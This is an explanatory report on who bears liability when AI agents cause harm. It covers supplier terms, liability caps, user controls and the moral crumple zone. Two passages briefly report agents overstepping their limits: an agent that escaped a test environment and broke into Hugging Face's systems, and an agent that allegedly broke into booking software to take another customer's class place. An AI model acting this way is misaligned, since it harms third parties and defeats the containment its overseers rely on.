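# Who answers for AI agents: terms of service, liability and user control

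## Agent products, their contracts and the meaning of control

An AI agent is a computer system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It might run code, send messages or make payments, often with little human approval. Most well-known agent products appeared in 2024 and 2025, and people now use them to write software, answer customers, book travel and handle money. Suppliers' contracts usually make the user responsible for what the agent does, but the user often has limited power to restrict, watch or stop the agent, or to reverse its mistakes.

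Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that some software companies in the United States have shifted risk management onto their users, and that this can undermine safety when responsibility is "decoupled from practical control". Lawyers disagree about how much of this problem existing law corrects.

### One payment and the parties behind it

Suppose a furniture workshop uses an agent to pay its bills, and a timber merchant emails an invoice for $4,800. The agent software sends a language model the text of the invoice, the workshop's standing instructions and a list of tools the model may call. The model replies with a request to call the payment tool, giving a name, an account number and an amount. Ordinary program code carries out the request and reports the result to the model, which then picks the next step. But the account number comes from the wrong document,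 so the money goes to a stranger. The agent then emails the stranger a payment notice containing the merchant's home address and bank details.

The model supplier trained the model and runs it on its own servers. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), such a company sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model, the time, and the customer account behind the request. It does not see the payment or the program that made it. The supplier can retrain the model, withdraw it or close the account, but it has no independent way of knowing which bank account belongs to the timber merchant. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it also cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools.

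Another company may have written the agent framework, the software (often called a software development kit, or SDK) that connects the model to tools, memory and permissions. That company decides which steps pause for approval by default and what gets logged. If the workshop runs the framework on its own machines, the company normally cannot see the payment and can change only later versions of the framework.

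The workshop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. It writes the standing instructions, picks the tools and decides whether the agent may access the bank account, but it cannot look inside the model. Its bookkeeper types requests, sees what the screen displays, and can refuse a payment if the software requires approval. The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* observes that the developer's instructions to a model override the user's for safety and security reasons, so even the bookkeeper's instructions have limited force. In a consumer product one person is both deployer and user, and contracts generally use "user" or "customer" for whoever accepted the terms.

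The timber merchant, as an outsider, knows only that the money has not come. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whose agent harmed them. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but Chocron and colleagues report that nothing in the traffic gave the company a standard way to identify OpenAI. The two companies discovered the link when their separate investigations met.

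Products divide these roles differently. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent and runs it on a virtual computer that it hosts. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, relies on OpenAI's models, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls or can see what the other contributed. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sorts the actors in the chain into seven kinds, counting the makers of tools and platforms separately. The longer the chain, the weaker the case for holding one party liable for everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that doing so makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, an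 argument that protects suppliers as much as users.

### Three kinds of contract and four kinds of clause

An open-source licence is a standing permission to use, copy and change published code, usually without payment or any dealings between the parties. It typically comes with no promises about the code. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they catalogued, including Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, had open-source frameworks. A workshop that builds on such code still needs a model, and if it rents one from a supplier, separate commercial terms apply to the model.

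Consumer terms are the standard conditions that an individual must accept or refuse as a whole when opening an account. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six suppliers reserved the right to change their terms, giving the consumer 30 days to accept the changes or leave.

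A large company buying an expensive system may get a negotiated agreement instead. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) advises such buyers to ask for specific promises about performance, higher limits on what the supplier will pay, and rights to audit the agent. It also says that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate such terms. Many businesses are therefore in much the same position as consumers. The lawyers and officials whom IMDA convened expected that, if the market decides who bears the risk, parties with less bargaining power may end up accepting most of it.

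Four kinds of clause do most of the work in these contracts:

- **Attribution clause.** Under this term the agent's actions count as the user's own. The misdirected $4,800 is then a payment the workshop made.
- **Warranty disclaimer.** The supplier provides the product "as is", with no promise that it works or suits any purpose. The workshop cannot complain that the supplier promised accurate payments.
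- **Liability cap.** This term limits what the supplier must pay, often to recent fees or a small fixed sum. If the workshop pays $30 a month and the cap is six months' fees, it can recover at most $180.
- **Indemnity.** One party promises to pay the other's losses and legal costs if an outsider makes a claim.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read 14 policy documents for nine coding tools and found that some suppliers require users to indemnify them, while one offers business customers a conditional indemnity. The attribution clause is the most specific to agents. More broadly, Treude found that the documents treat delegating work to an agent as no different from using a tool, so the user is equally responsible however much the agent did unaided.

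### Three senses of responsibility

When people ask who is responsible for the misdirected payment, they may be asking who owes money under a contract. The clauses above largely settle that between the workshop and its supplier. Both parties accepted them, and a court will often enforce them. But Clifford Chance notes that some jurisdictions do not let a contract exclude certain liabilities, such as liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

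They may instead mean who must compensate an injured outsider. This is mostly a matter for tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. In negligence, the best-known tort, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognises. The timber merchant whose bank details went to a stranger might try such a claim. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another customer's place. That customer, who had agreed to nothing, might also try a negligence claim. Under the doctrine of privity, as IMDA explains, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it or be bound by it. The user's acceptance of an attribution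 clause therefore does not take away the outsider's right to sue the supplier.

Contracts still matter to such a claim. If the merchant sues the supplier and wins, an indemnity can let the supplier recover what it paid from the workshop. If the workshop has gone bankrupt, the supplier bears the loss. IMDA adds that in Singapore, the parties' contracts can also influence whether a court finds a duty of care.

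Responsibility can also mean owing duties to a regulator. A data protection authority that investigates the leaked bank details will apply the statute, whatever the workshop and its supplier agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in an employment case, *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc* (2002). A restaurant employee had agreed to take any employment dispute to private arbitration. Waffle House dismissed him after he had a seizure, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, sued the company. The Court rejected Waffle House's argument that the arbitration agreement barred the suit. According to the State Bar of Michigan, it relied mainly on the agency's statutory power to sue and on the point that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". Many technology agreements make the customer responsible for legal compliance. By itself, such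 a term can settle which party reimburses the other, but it does not limit whom a regulator can pursue.

### Five operational controls

"Control" also needs to be broken down, because a user may be able to block large payments but not recall one. The checklist for the cases that follow has five operational controls.

| Control | What it lets the user do | Example from the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Restrict in advance what the agent can reach, spend or do without approval | A person must approve any payment above $1,000 |
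| See | Follow what the agent is doing, and find out later what it did | A log shows which document supplied the account number |
| Stop | Halt the agent partway through a task | The bookkeeper cancels the payment run before the bank gets the order |
| Undo | Put things back as they were | The workshop gets the $4,800 back |
| Configure or keep stable | Choose the agent's settings and version, and prevent unannounced changes | The workshop stays on the model version it tested on last year's invoices |

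The catalogue by Staufer and colleagues is the best survey of what agent products offer. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers used public documents and did not test the products, so their counts show only what suppliers had documented.

They found that four browser agents asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns of a legal risk if suppliers make users approve actions after the fact, because a harmful outcome can then be presented as the user's own decision. A request for approval limits an agent only if the user can still refuse and knows enough to do so.

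Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed records of each action, and six gave only summaries. Detailed records help to catch mistakes and, later, to prove who could have caught them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can properly assess liability without traces showing who controlled each part of a workflow and when someone could have intervened.

Twenty agents had documented ways to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four others, although those agents ran on their own. Some business platforms offered only a switch that halts every agent at once.

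Undoing an action is the hardest of the five. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The misdirected payment fails the last two, because the workshop has no authority over the stranger's account and the stranger has both the money and the merchant's details. If the stranger sends the money back, that compensates for the error without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes completed financial settlements as irreversible.

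Restoring a backup can do damage even when the backup is perfect. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer add legitimate work, and then restored the saved copy, which brought back the original text but erased the later work. They also rated 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 tools rated above the read-only level, 115 fell into the most severe class. These ratings are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions gave the same rating to only 75 of the 148 tools he rated, though nearly all of his other ratings were more severe. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability, and rarer still for outside effects such as a payment.

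The fifth control is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong when it is missing. All six suppliers that Pandit and colleagues studied could change the service itself without notice. A workshop may test an agent on a hundred old invoices and find no errors, then a month later be running a different model under the same name.

### The least-cost avoider

Economists and lawyers have a standard answer to the question of who should bear a loss: the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If that party pays for accidents, it has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention is worth the money. A related rule in US negligence law, the Learned Hand test, says when a precaution is worth taking. A party is at fault for omitting a precaution if

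B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose one payment in 2,000 goes to the wrong account and the typical loss is $4,800. The expected loss is $2.40 per payment. If checking every account number by hand costs $3 in wages, the bookkeeper is not careless for skipping it. A few lines of code that compare each number with a saved list of payees cost a fraction of a cent per payment, and leaving them out looks like a mistake by whoever could have added them.

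The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost will often be the supplier. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that developers are generally the least-cost avoiders because they choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost across customers through the price. Others can hardly detect defects in an opaque system, let alone repair them. Cost therefore depends on control, because a party must be able to prevent a harm to be its least-cost avoider.

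A user with no stop button and no log can still refuse to give the agent access to a bank account, and for a user who understands the danger, that may be the cheapest precaution anyone could take. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate, and argues that holding only the developer accountable would make little sense. He wants users' accountability to grow with their capacity to make informed decisions about using the system. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, also discusses a doctor but draws nearly the opposite lesson. The doctor often looks like the cheapest avoider because they are the most visible person at the moment of injury, but they lack meaningful control over the risks built into the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Segal would put liability on whoever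 can best observe and govern those risks at scale.

The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on what the doctor knew and could have done about it, a question of fact that the checklist helps to answer. Some harms, though, have no single cheapest avoider. The payee check, for example, needs code that the framework maker can write once for all its customers and a list of genuine accounts that only the workshop has. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's view that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control.

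## What the terms of agent products say

Suppliers' standard contracts rarely share liability the way Buiten proposes. Most put almost all of it on the user and promise very little control in exchange. Suppliers revise these documents often, so the terms may have changed since the dates given below.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, probably has the broadest attribution clause of any major supplier's terms. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, is the SpaceX company that makes the Grok models. Its consumer terms define "Agentic Actions" as whatever Grok does autonomously on a user's behalf, such as running code, sending messages, changing files or dealing with a bank. The user, not the company, is responsible for all of it, including "any consequences, costs, or liabilities arising therefrom". Children may use the service from the age of 13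 with a parent's permission, and the parent is then responsible for all their use of it.

The next paragraph of the same terms contains a narrower sentence, in which the user accepts liability for "any Agentic Actions you direct". If someone asks Grok to tidy one folder and it deletes another, the broad sentence covers the deletion, but under the narrower one the user could argue that nobody directed it.

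Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, define a similar term, "Actions", as steps that the service takes for the user based on the user's inputs, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The user is responsible for all of them and promises that directing Claude, Anthropic's model, to act will not break any law. Anthropic warns that actions may not "operate as you intended", so the user is responsible even for actions they never wanted. It also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is sensible for a paragraph of text but too late for an email the agent has already sent.

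X, the social network, changed its terms on 9 October 2026. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), users are responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, keeps a copy of the January version, in which the equivalent clause listed inputs, prompts and outputs but no actions. X says the new wording better reflects responsibilities that users already had.

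The coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build, has a clause that is more closely tied to a choice by the user. The *Terms of Service* of its maker, Anysphere, cover a feature that runs the agent's code without anyone reviewing it first. Anysphere promises to label the feature clearly, and a user who switches it on assumes all the risks, including outages and lost data. That user has at least made a specific decision after a specific warning. But another clause, which ConductAtlas copied from the version dated 3 September 2026, makes users bear all the risks of any code suggestion, whether or not they turned on automatic execution. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates that clause to June 2025.

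In OpenAI's *Service Terms*, an "Action" is an outside website or service that interacts with a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT. The person who builds the GPT chooses the Action and must make sure that it follows OpenAI's rules for developers, even if someone else uses the GPT. Ordinary users must still check what ChatGPT produces, with human review "as appropriate", in the wording that Treude quotes. Replit, which hosts a coding agent, accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of content on its service.

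X, SpaceXSI and Cursor are corporate affiliates, so their similar terms are weaker evidence of an industry practice than similar terms from three independent companies would be.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Anthropic and SpaceXSI both supply the agent's actions, as well as the text it writes, "as is", and both limit what they will pay. Anthropic's cap is the greater of $100 and the user's fees for the previous six months. X used the same formula before the October changes, according to the copy of its terms in ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* (2026). The clause index in ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* still lists a $100 cap for the new version. OpenAI's consumer cap, also copied by ConductAtlas, is the greater of $100 and twelve months' fees.

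SpaceXSI caps its liability at the greater of $100 and whatever the user has paid under the terms, without limiting those payments to a set period. The cap doesn't apply to SpaceXSI's own wilful misconduct or gross negligence, meaning very serious carelessness. Anthropic names no such exception, although its cap applies only as far as the law allows.

Users may also have to compensate the provider. Anthropic requires users to indemnify it for claims and losses related to their use of the service or its actions. Replit's indemnity, as Treude quotes it, covers any loss Replit suffers "as a result of your use of the platform". Cursor's is narrower and covers unauthorised use, breaches of law or other people's rights, and content the user submitted.

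### A $50,000 loss on a $20 subscription

Suppose a user pays $20 a month and has subscribed for two years. The agent deletes customer records that cost $50,000 to rebuild. Under a cap set at the greater of $100 and six months' fees, the most the supplier can owe is

max($100, 6 × $20) = $120

The user bears the other $49,880, or 99.76% of the loss. OpenAI's twelve-month formula gives $240, and SpaceXSI's gives $480 if all the payments fell under the same terms. The six-month formula would cover the whole loss only if the user paid about $8,333 a month.

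A user also needs a valid claim to recover anything up to the cap, and the disclaimers may rule one out. Anthropic excludes liability for all damages, including direct ones, before setting the cap. SpaceXSI excludes damages for lost data, which is the loss in this example. Even a valid claim for $120 is hardly worth bringing, because a lawyer would cost more. Users with the same complaint might normally share the expense in a class action, but SpaceXSI and X have their users waive the right to one where the law permits.

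Suppose the deleted records belonged to an outsider, who sues Anthropic and wins $50,000. If a court enforced the indemnity as written, the user could owe Anthropic the full $50,000 plus its reasonable legal fees. The indemnity has no cap, and the $120 cap limits only what Anthropic owes the user.

### Which controls the contracts promise

Neither SpaceXSI's consumer terms nor Anthropic's clauses on actions, warranties and liability provide for a log of what the agent did, a way to stop it during a task or a way to undo its work. Where suppliers' terms mention controls, they mostly make them the user's duty. SpaceXSI makes users solely responsible for "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place", but a consumer who runs Grok on the company's servers can do this only with the controls the company has chosen to build.

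Under SpaceXSI's terms, the user owns the "Output", but the definition of Output excludes system metadata and logs, and another clause gives the company sole ownership of diagnostic and usage data. After an accident, the user therefore has no contractual claim to the evidence that might show what went wrong. The terms also allow SpaceXSI to disable agent actions that break its rules, while the user's equivalent is to stop using the service or close the account.

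The contracts offer even less on undoing actions and keeping the product stable. Anthropic accepts no liability if it changes its services without notice. In a clause copied by ConductAtlas (2026), Anysphere takes the same position, even on paid features, and advises users to keep their own copies of their content. This is good advice, and following it could cut the $50,000 loss to the cost of restoring a backup, but it leaves all the work to the user.

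Staufer and colleagues found that many agents have a stop option, but users of these consumer products are not entitled to one, so the supplier could remove it without breaking a promise.

### Better terms for businesses

Business customers get better terms, but these help little when an agent makes a costly mistake. The enterprise version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), also dated 27 October, promises that the service will perform materially as its documentation describes. If it does not, the company can try to fix the fault or let the customer leave with a refund for the unused period. The customer has no other remedy under that promise, so it will not recover the $50,000 this way. The promise also does not cover faults caused by the model's output or by combining the service with other companies' software that SpaceXSI has not approved, although agents do most of their useful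 work through such combinations.

These terms cap each side's liability at twelve months' fees. For a firm that pays $5,000 a month, the cap is $60,000, which is enough in principle to cover the whole loss. But SpaceXSI also excludes indirect damages, which it defines to include lost data, lost profits and business interruption, unless gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct caused them. Much of the dispute would probably be about whether the cost of rebuilding records is an indirect loss.

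SpaceXSI also indemnifies business customers if an outsider claims that their authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property, and the cap does not limit this indemnity. It would help a customer accused of copying someone's code, but not one whose agent paid the wrong person. In return, a firm that builds its own product on Grok must indemnify SpaceXSI against any outsider's claim related to that product.

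Business customers also have to keep their own records. SpaceXSI normally deletes their inputs and outputs within 30 days of the end of a session. With Zero Data Retention, it deletes them within an hour, and the customer is solely responsible for keeping any copies it needs. Customers may not deliberately submit personal data except through this option. A firm that discovers a mistake in a client's file six weeks after a session will therefore normally have only its own log.

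A business may be covered by consumer terms, depending on how it uses a product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply to customers who connect to its models through an API key, the credential that lets their own software call the model. Companies that use Claude.ai or a subscription of the $20-a-month kind fall under the consumer terms. A three-person accountancy firm may therefore be bound by consumer terms but lack the legal protection that consumers often have.

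### Open-source licences

Open-source agent frameworks have the shortest terms. Google released its coding agent Gemini CLI under the Apache License 2.0, and LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, uses the MIT licence. Under the MIT licence, the authors supply the code "as is" and accept no liability for any claim or damages. Under Apache 2.0, contributors are also not liable for damages unless they have accepted liability in writing or the law imposes it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

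Neither licence has an attribution clause assigning responsibility for what an agent does when someone runs it. Neither requires ordinary users to indemnify the authors. Under Apache 2.0, however, someone who redistributes the code and chooses to offer customers a warranty may charge for it, but must protect the original contributors from any resulting liability.

A disclaimer of all liability is easier to defend when users can modify the agent framework themselves, because this gives them control. A workshop with a programmer can add a spending limit to the framework, make it record every payment and keep an old version running for years. But if the framework uses a rented model, the provider can still change that model.

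| Terms | The agent's actions | Most the supplier owes the user | Indemnity | Control promised to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | User responsible for all "Actions" | Greater of $100 and six months' fees | User protects supplier | No log, stop or undo |
| SpaceXSI, consumer | User responsible for all "Agentic Actions" | Greater of $100 and fees paid, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | User protects supplier, except in Europe | No log, stop or undo |
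| SpaceXSI, enterprise | Customer must check outputs and answers for its own users | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | Each protects the other against certain claims | Performance in line with the documentation |
| Apache 2.0 | No clause | Nothing, unless the law requires it or a contributor agrees | None from ordinary users | Freedom to change the code and keep a version |

### Two studies of suppliers' terms

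Two studies suggest that the consumer contracts above are typical. Treude started from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants, checked it against industry lists, and kept the tools whose terms were public. Two researchers separately read the terms and sorted the clauses by who owned the output, who bore responsibility, what happened to data, and how far the wording accounted for delegated work. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

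All nine suppliers combined rights over the output with responsibility for it, so a developer who owns the code an agent writes also answers for its faults. Treude thinks this made sense when the tool was a sophisticated autocomplete and a person approved each line. It makes less sense when an agent plans and deploys a whole change. The suppliers rarely showed these duties inside their products, so a developer may have seen them only once, when opening an account.

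Pandit and colleagues took a more structured approach, writing 59 questions about service quality, inputs, outputs and legal rights and applying them to 21 documents from six suppliers. Two annotators read each supplier's terms. In 57 cases only one of them recorded a relevant passage, and in 29 they recorded different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms resolved these 86 discrepancies, out of roughly 354 answers. If researchers with a detailed codebook disagree this often, an ordinary customer has little chance of reading the terms correctly.

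All six suppliers made users liable for inputs and outputs and accepted no liability for either. None explained how a user could control the outputs. Pandit and colleagues point out that an output depends on the model, the supplier's hidden instructions and the user's request, and that the user can change only the request. They also found that Mistral, the French supplier, forbade customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to. Such a term could make it harder for regulators to learn about failures.

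Because suppliers' terms are similar, unhappy customers may also struggle to find better ones elsewhere. Pandit and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of 13 suppliers by Lilian Edwards and colleagues, which found that the suppliers unconditionally assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content to users. Edwards and colleagues doubted that competition would produce fairer terms.

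Both studies have gaps. Treude calls the findings preliminary, and the coverage is uneven. The only document for Amazon's coding assistant is a 2023 service level agreement. Pandit and colleagues took the position of a consumer in the European Union and left out business accounts and Grok. Their questions cover inputs and outputs but have no separate category for agents' actions. More importantly, neither study tested products or examined court decisions, so they cannot show how often users suffer losses they could not have prevented, whether suppliers compensate customers voluntarily, or whether a judge would enforce the clauses.

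### The suppliers' case

Suppliers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. The user picks the task, supplies the data and decides what the agent may access, while the supplier often cannot see how much harm a mistake could do. For the same $20, one subscriber may let an agent rename holiday photographs and another may give it the only copy of a customer database. A supplier that covered every loss would have to charge the first subscriber for the second one's risks or inspect how each used the product. The owner of the database knows what it is worth and can back it up or insure it.

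Anthropic states in its terms that it would not offer its services under them without the limits on its liability. SpaceXSI tells business customers that its prices reflect how the contract divides the risk. The argument for limiting liability is even stronger for free software, whose developers receive no fees from which to pay damages and may never learn who uses their code. Many would presumably stop publishing if one mistake could bankrupt them.

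The strength of the argument from price depends on how often agents cause large losses. A supplier with a million subscribers paying $20 a month has revenue of $240 million a year. If one subscriber in 10,000 lost $50,000 each year, full compensation would cost $5 million, or about 42 cents per subscriber per month. If the rate were one in 100, it would cost $500 million, more than twice the supplier's revenue. The contracts don't include failure rates, so a customer cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth.

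A faulty update could also damage thousands of customers' systems in one night, and a supplier with no cap on its liability might go out of business. This is a good reason to have some cap, but not to make users responsible, because only the supplier could have tested or delayed the update.

The suppliers' argument is much stronger for some accidents than for others. If a user gives an agent the password to a live database when a test copy would have done, the user made a dangerous choice and should bear much of the loss. If the user sets sensible permissions and the agent misreads a clear instruction, the argument is weaker. The supplier can reply that it warned everyone that agents make mistakes. That warning is a reason to keep backups, but users cannot predict from it which instruction the agent will misread. If the supplier replaces the model and a task that had worked for months fails,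 the user has done nothing differently. The attribution clauses of Anthropic and SpaceXSI treat all three accidents alike.

Suppliers can draw finer distinctions when they have a reason to. For consumers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, SpaceXSI drops the user's indemnity and accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. The attribution clause still applies to them, but the company evidently can offer the product on milder terms. Unlike the consumer clause on agentic actions, its intellectual property indemnity for businesses takes fault into account. It excludes output that the customer "intentionally or recklessly prompted" to be infringing, so a customer who infringed by accident may still be protected.

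OpenAI goes further and ties protection to the use of controls. Its service terms, as Treude quotes them, indemnify enterprise customers against claims about output, except where the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A business that switches off the filters to save time therefore takes the risk itself. The indemnity also excludes beta products and would not cover the customer's own deleted records, and "ignored" is vague enough to include a warning that a tired employee clicked past. Still, the exclusion is useful because it gives customers a reason to use the safety features and OpenAI a reason to build them, since OpenAI can invoke the exclusion only if the features exist.

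## Why people are blamed for automated systems: the moral crumple zone

Long before AI agents existed, people who supervised automated machines often took the blame when the machines failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can end up absorbing the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology. Elish first posted the paper in 2016, when the main examples were aircraft, power plants and early self-driving cars.

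If the moral crumple zone argument is right, contracts that make users answer for their agents continue an old habit of blaming the wrong people. The contracts look fairer if people in charge of machines mostly deserve the blame they get.

### Three accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get in because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also couldn't read the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off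 the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

So the operators could act, but the information they had was wrong. Within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed it mainly to human error. The president's commission of inquiry described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that other people's decisions got less attention. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a filter that kept clogging, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

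The crew of Air France Flight 447 had more control. In 2009 their Airbus A330 was flying from Brazil to France when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that reading, so it switched off and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. The computer also stopped preventing manoeuvres that could cause a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although pilots need to push it down to recover from a stall. His colleague pushed it down, but neither could feel through the control sticks what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

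Elish concedes that these pilots had enough information to save the aircraft. French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's responses, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. CNN left the known problem and the replacements to the second half of its story.

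In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the woman as a person. The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact, and reports differed on whether she was checking the car's screen or watching a show on her phone. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

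This is the hardest of the three cases for Elish, because one press of the brake might have prevented the death. She replies that the job itself may have been unreasonable, because researchers already knew a lot about people's inability to stay alert while a machine does the work.

### How control returns at the worst moment

The general mechanism has five steps:

1. A machine takes over the routine work, and its makers present it as more reliable than a person.
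2. A rule, a job description or a contract keeps a person formally in charge.
3. That person gets less practice and pays less attention.
4. The machine meets a situation it cannot handle and hands back control, often with seconds to spare.
5. The person makes a mistake, and the inquiry or the press finds human error.

Decades of research on how people work with machines support the third step. Elish cites studies in which pilots' awareness generally fell as automation increased, and others in which their skills faded. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring computers that flew the plane.

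The best example of the second step is a decades-old US aviation regulation, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Courts have consistently upheld it. The rules for certifying autopilots also put responsibility on the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has officially worked correctly and only the pilot can have failed.

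The steps describe Flight 447 almost exactly. They fit Three Mile Island less well, because the automatic pumps there were working and the operators turned them off. In both cases, someone had to make an urgent decision about a machine whose state they could not properly see.

Google decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem and turned to cars that would not need a human backup. Tesla instead proposed in 2015 that the driver approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. An AI agent that asks its user to approve a payment works in much the same way. In both cases, the approval could later be used to blame the person who gave it.

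Some operators escape blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents. If a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, the machine released a dose but reported that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer, and Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not know anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. Operators are most likely to be blamed when the failure is sudden and public and they seem to have had a chance to stop it.

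Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate a concept, and they cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and did not examine legal liability. But she warns that perceptions can influence the law through press coverage and official reports, and that people who believe they were at fault may never use their rights. For example, a customer who feels foolish for trusting an agent may not ask whether a court would enforce the supplier's disclaimer.

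### Does blame require control?

Calling blame misplaced assumes that people deserve it only for things they could have influenced and had some chance of foreseeing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied this idea to machines that learn. Traditionally the manufacturer or the operator answers for what a machine does. But if the machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and therefore concluded that society faces a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

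Matthias argues that nobody may deserve the blame for what an automated system does, but Elish observes that people usually blame someone anyway.

A supplier can predict how often an agent will make mistakes without being able to predict each one, which weakens the argument for the gap. It may not know which invoice the agent will misread, but it can run the agent on 10,000 invoices and count the errors. If it finds 40 and sells the product as reliable, it deserves blame for that decision. A user who has seen the same figure and still skips every check deserves some blame too. Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although the law often makes people pay for harm without proof that they did anything wrong, as in many product liability cases.

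*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018), a later paper that began from the debate about autonomous weapons, proposes two conditions meant to prevent the gap. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The misdirected invoice payment fails this condition because the workshop's reason for paying was to settle a debt to its timber merchant. The second, tracing, requires the system to be designed so that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person who helped design or operate it.

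Neither condition requires anyone to approve every step, so a user could have meaningful control over an agent that works alone all night. A user could also click "approve" 200 times a day without having meaningful control. An attribution clause names a human for every outcome, but it doesn't change how the system is built, which is Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's concern.

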